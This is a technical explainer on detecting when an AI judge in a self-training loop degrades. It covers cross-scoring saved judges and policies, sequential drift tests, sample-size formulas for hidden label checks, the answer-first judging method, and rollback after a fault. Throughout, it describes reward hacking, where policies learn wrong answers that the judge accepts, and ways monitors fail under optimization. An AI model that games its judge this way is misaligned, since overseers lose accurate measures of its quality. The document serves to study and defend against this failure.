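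A model that checks the judge can fail along with it if both are trained in the same loop. *RecurSE* (2026) trained a judge together with a checker that audits the judge's work. For about 130 training steps, the judge's accuracy against human labels and the checker's reliability rose together. With further training, the two no longer moved together and the checker got worse at auditing, which the paper attributes to overfitting on stylistic quirks in the training data.

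Most of these signals don't test any of the four claims about the judge, because they don't involve true answers. Tied scores are an exception. If the judge gives every answer to a prompt the same score, selecting by score brings no improvement, so the judge is no longer ahead of the policy on that prompt.

### Scoring every policy with every judge

In a loop that retrains its judge, a rising score can come from the policy, the judge or both. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to separate them. The developer saves the policy and the judge from every round, then has each judge score each policy's outputs on the same prompts. The judge has drifted if two saved judges score the same outputs differently, and the policy has changed if one judge scores two saved policies differently.

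Suppose the judge in a self-training loop accepted 60% of outputs in round 1 and 75% in round 2. Running the round 1 judge on the round 2 outputs, and the round 2 judge on the round 1 outputs, distinguishes between several explanations for the increase.

| Invented example | Judge 1 on policy 1 | Judge 1 on policy 2 | Judge 2 on policy 1 | Judge 2 on policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better policy | 60% | 75% | 60% | 75% |
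| More lenient judge | 60% | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Some of both | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| New judge favours new policy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 75% |

In the "some of both" row, the policy accounts for 5 of the 15 points and the judge for 10. The last row is harder to interpret because the new judge may detect a real improvement that the old one missed, or it may share the new policy's flaws.

Even the "better policy" row shows only that both judges score the outputs higher. In the self-judging experiment with Qwen3-4B, the original judge accepted far more of the wrong answers after training than before, and this result would have fallen in the "better policy" row. Cross-scoring therefore detects judge drift, but it cannot test claims about accuracy without true verdicts.

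One way to test a judge's accuracy is to have the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of outputs that people have already rated. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) developed such a test for AI judges that monitor commercial products. The outputs and the human ratings stay the same, so the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings can change only if the judge changes.

Checking this gap repeatedly can cause false alarms, because each check adds another chance of one. A common practice is to run a significance test at the 5% level every time a new score arrives. Li found that this raised an alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

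Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the score fits the suspected change and below 1 if it does not. As long as the judge stays the same, the expected stake remains 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer looks. The actual threshold is higher because the method tests several scoring criteria and both directions of change. When Li replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge, the method detected judge drift in all 60 runs. But because the method tracks the average gap on each criterion, it can miss a judge that becomes too lenient on some outputs and too harsh on others.

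A developer needs a judge's weights to save it, because a model behind an online service can change while its name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same experiment with the same dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. The measured effect was strong in May but absent from all eight repeats in June. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation.

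A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an earlier audit of Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, in which only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion produced a robust gain.

A fixed reference also becomes less useful as new kinds of failure appear. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the old references when adding new ones, and rescoring some saved policies with both so that results remain comparable.

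### Hidden checks on the current policy's outputs

To test the judge's accuracy on current outputs directly, a developer has to draw a random sample of the policy's outputs each round, get a true verdict on each from a source that the loop never uses, and count how often the judge is right. The same labels show whether the judge is still ahead of the policy. Over several rounds, they also show how well the judge's accuracy has held under optimization so far, but not how accurate it would be on a policy that training has not yet reached.

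The sample has to be large. To detect a fall in the judge's accuracy from p₁ to p₂ between two rounds, the number of labelled outputs needed in each round is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 80% to 75%, this comes to 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,100 outputs per round.

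| Fall in the judge's accuracy | Labelled outputs needed per round |
|---|---|
| 80% to 65% | 135 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 |

Many of the runs in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* used audits of 128 questions. By this formula, a sample of that size reliably detects only falls of about 15 percentage points or more.

Testing in every round requires even more labels. If a developer plans ten tests and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, each test can have only a 0.5% chance. Detecting the fall from 80% to 75% then takes about 1,850 labels per round.

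Overall accuracy may also be the wrong metric to track, because reward hacking works mainly through wrong answers that the judge accepts. Detecting a rise in the false-positive rate from 30% to 40% takes about 350 wrong answers per round. If the policy is wrong 20% of the time, the developer has to label nearly 1,800 outputs to find that many.

It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and use them to correct its later scores. If the judge accepts a share t of the right answers, a share f of the wrong ones and a share P of all outputs, the policy's accuracy is

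(P − f) / (t − f).

In the self-judging experiment with Qwen3-4B, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651 before training, and P was 0.938 afterwards. The formula gives an accuracy of 92%, but the true accuracy was 20%. The correction failed because training had raised f to about 0.91. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds these error rates into its estimates and warns of bias when a judge performs unevenly across the outputs. One version of its method allows different error rates for different groups of outputs, but those rates can become outdated too.

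### How many labels a judge can save

A developer might hope to label fewer outputs by combining a small number of true verdicts with many from the judge. The usual method averages the judge's verdicts over a large sample, then subtracts the judge's bias, estimated from the labelled outputs. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how much labelling this can save when the goal is to estimate the policy's true accuracy.

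They prove that when answers are marked only right or wrong, no unbiased method using the same random samples can beat an optimally weighted version of this one. That version cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy is, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can save at most half of the labels, however many verdicts it gives.

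A judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the policy, so the theorem applies to any judge no more accurate than that, including many that look accurate. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time, and the judge rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. The judge is also right 80% of the time, but only half of its rejections are correct. With a judge like this in both rounds, detecting a fall in the policy's accuracy from 80% to 75% would take about 700 labels per round, instead of 1,100 without the judge.

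A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still not reduce the number of labels a developer needs. If the policy is right 95% of the time and the judge rejects a random 5% of its answers, the judge's verdicts are correct for about 90% of all answers. Its average score equals the policy's accuracy, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong. The developer cannot know in advance that the average score is unbiased and needs labels to check.

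The reduction in labels was usually small in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, right-or-wrong verdicts cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, they never cut it by that much. Using the judge's probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped a little.

Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from a factor of two to eight. In self-training, the savings can therefore be larger in the early rounds. Once the policy catches up with its judge, the developer needs more true labels, and the judge also becomes less trustworthy.

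### Making the judge answer first

Another check, for questions with a definite answer, is to have the judge solve the problem itself and pass the policy's answer only if the two match. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* tested two versions. In one, the judge sees the policy's answer but must write its own before comparing them. In the other, the judge never sees the policy's answer, and a program compares the two.

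This limits the false-positive rate. Suppose the policy's answer to a question is wrong. The judge accepts it only if it has reached the same answer, in which case the judge is wrong too. On the questions that the policy gets wrong, the judge therefore cannot accept more often than it errs:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's solving accuracy on those questions.

In the paper's test of this, Qwen3-4B judged the reward-hacked answers. It solved 93% of the problems on its own, so if it had solved each problem independently and then compared answers, it could have accepted at most 7% of the wrong ones. When it was instructed to recompute the answer but not required to commit to one first, it accepted 71.9%. The answer it was shown must therefore have influenced its verdicts. It may have copied that answer into its own reasoning or skipped the calculation altogether.

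In an audit of 128 questions, making the judge write its own answer first cut its false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, even though it could still see the policy's answer. Hiding the policy's answer gave a similarly low rate on the full set of 1,319 questions, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B also improved when it had to answer first, accepting only 3.5% of the wrong answers.

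The method can also supply the training reward. In three runs, the judge solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed about the same, so the reward kept the judge's scores from inflating but did not improve the policy.

These results depended on the judge being far better at the problems than the policy, which had to answer without reasoning. If the policy and judge reason equally well, they will tend to fail on the same questions. If the judge can solve only 10% of the questions the policy gets wrong, the ceiling is 90%, which offers almost no protection. Exceeding the ceiling shows that the judge depends on the answer it is shown, but a judge that stays below it may still depend on that answer.

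In the programming test, a judge picks its favourite of 16 programs. When a judge with 8 billion parameters wrote its own solution first, the gap between its approval rate and the pass rate on the hidden tests fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. The method did not help a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose solutions were mostly wrong, and the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

Having the judge answer each question before grading tests how accurately it grades the current outputs. During training, it also tests how accurate the judge remains as the model is optimized against its grades. The method needs answers that a program can match, so it does not work for essays or for proofs that can take many valid forms. The paper suggests that a judge could instead commit to grading criteria or to tests that a program can run, but leaves this to future work.

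### Tests under conditions that training never used

A loop usually evaluates its policy with a fixed time limit, a fixed prompt and the tools used in training. Changing those conditions can reveal losses that don't show up in the usual score. In Moser and colleagues' example, each update speeds up one task and loses another, and a longer time limit would reveal the loss from the first update.

One recommendation is to give the judge a fixed time budget in each round, which keeps training fast, and to evaluate it occasionally with a larger one. The occasional evaluation tests whether the judge's verdicts stay accurate when it has more time, but it misses any fault that extra time does not expose. Losses can also build up between evaluations. In the example, a developer who retests after every third update may already have lost three tasks. It is still an open question how fast such losses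 can grow if the system adapts to the schedule.

The judge's instructions are another condition to vary. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* had several models judge the same 1,920 programs under strict and lenient instructions, again picking one of 16 for each problem. Under strict instructions, Llama 3.1 8B approved its picks 11 percentage points less often than they passed the hidden tests, and under lenient ones it approved them 72 points more often. Since the programs were the same, the level of the score depended mostly on how the instructions were worded.

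Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Together, Failing Apart*, ran a broader test of this kind on agents that train together with a collection of written skills. A skill is a short set of instructions the agent derived from earlier tasks. During training, these systems tend to keep a change to the skills if it helps the current policy. After training, people or programs may edit the skills while the policy stays the same.

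The CODA audit keeps the policy and the choice of skills for each task fixed. A language model rewrites the skills in three ways: with new wording but the same meaning, with steps missing or irrelevant text added, and with a wrong strategy. The researchers also run the agent without skills. They tested four training methods in six settings, and the table gives the success rates. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of the benefit from skills that the worst rewrite removed.

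| Training method and benchmark | Original skills | Worst rewrite | No skills | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 88.8% | 78.6% | 74.5% | 71% |
| SkillRL, online shopping (WebShop) | 52.4% | 47.4% | 45.9% | 77% |
| ReSkill, science tasks (ScienceWorld) | 50.3% | 39.4% | 34.2% | 68% |
| ReSkill, household tasks (ALFWorld) | 76.9% | 64.3% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Evolving-RL, websites (Mind2Web) | 25.2% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 52% |
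| ARISE, mathematics (AMC23) | 87.4% | 80.9% | 75.3% | 54% |

In three of the six settings, rewording the skills without changing their meaning did the most damage. Rewording changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, compared with 6% to 8% between two runs with the original skills. In five settings, the policy also became more sensitive to at least one kind of rewrite during training.

Feng and colleagues explain that if every round keeps the version of the skills that works best for the current policy, no rewrite that the search already considered can improve performance. Real systems do not search this thoroughly, but none of the 18 combinations of setting and rewrite improved performance beyond the noise. The audit is limited because the rewrites come from another model and only three kinds count towards the worst case. It is also unclear whether larger systems would be less fragile.

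CODA tests a policy and its skills, but a judge trained alongside a policy could come to depend on that policy's wording in the same way. A developer could check for this by rewording the policy's outputs without changing whether they are correct, then comparing how many verdicts change with how many change when the judge scores the original outputs twice. This would test whether the judge stays accurate when the outputs shift slightly, although a judge that is consistently wrong would pass.

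### Responding to an alarm

The simplest response to a worsening judge is to stop training. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, true answers to 1% of the training problems, about 170, were enough to find a good stopping point. Accuracy peaked at almost the same step on every test set, so any of them could have been used to choose when to stop. So few labels can reveal a collapse because it is a large change, but they would not reliably reveal a decline of a few points.

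If training has already gone too far, the developer can roll back to the last round that passed the hidden check. The round with the highest reward may be the worst choice, since reward hacking raises the reward. Cross-scoring with some true labels helps the developer decide what to restore. If the new judge makes more mistakes than the old one on the same outputs, the developer should restore the old judge. If the judge has not changed but the policy's errors have become more convincing, restoring the policy alone only delays the problem, because the same judge will reward the same errors again.

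A rollback also has to remove whatever the faulty round left behind. Gong and colleagues warn that removing the source of a problem can leave its effects in later versions of the system. In a self-training loop, these may include stored preference pairs, majority-vote labels and judges trained on the faulty outputs. The developer therefore needs a record of which data and models went into each round, and should check whether the fault returns when training resumes. Gong and colleagues also advise against letting the system that proposes an update approve it, especially when the update changes the judge.

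The right fix depends on why the judge is getting worse. Slower updates, which helped in Sarr's toy experiment, address drift in the judge. They don't help when a frozen judge becomes less accurate because the outputs have changed. That judge needs new labels on the latest outputs, from a source that can recognize the errors it misses.

The labels from the hidden check are an obvious source of training data for the judge, because they already cover current outputs. But once the developer trains the judge on them, they are no longer hidden, and the next check needs a fresh sample. Repeatedly using the same labels to choose the best round also makes them less reliable, though more slowly, because the choice begins to overfit to that sample.
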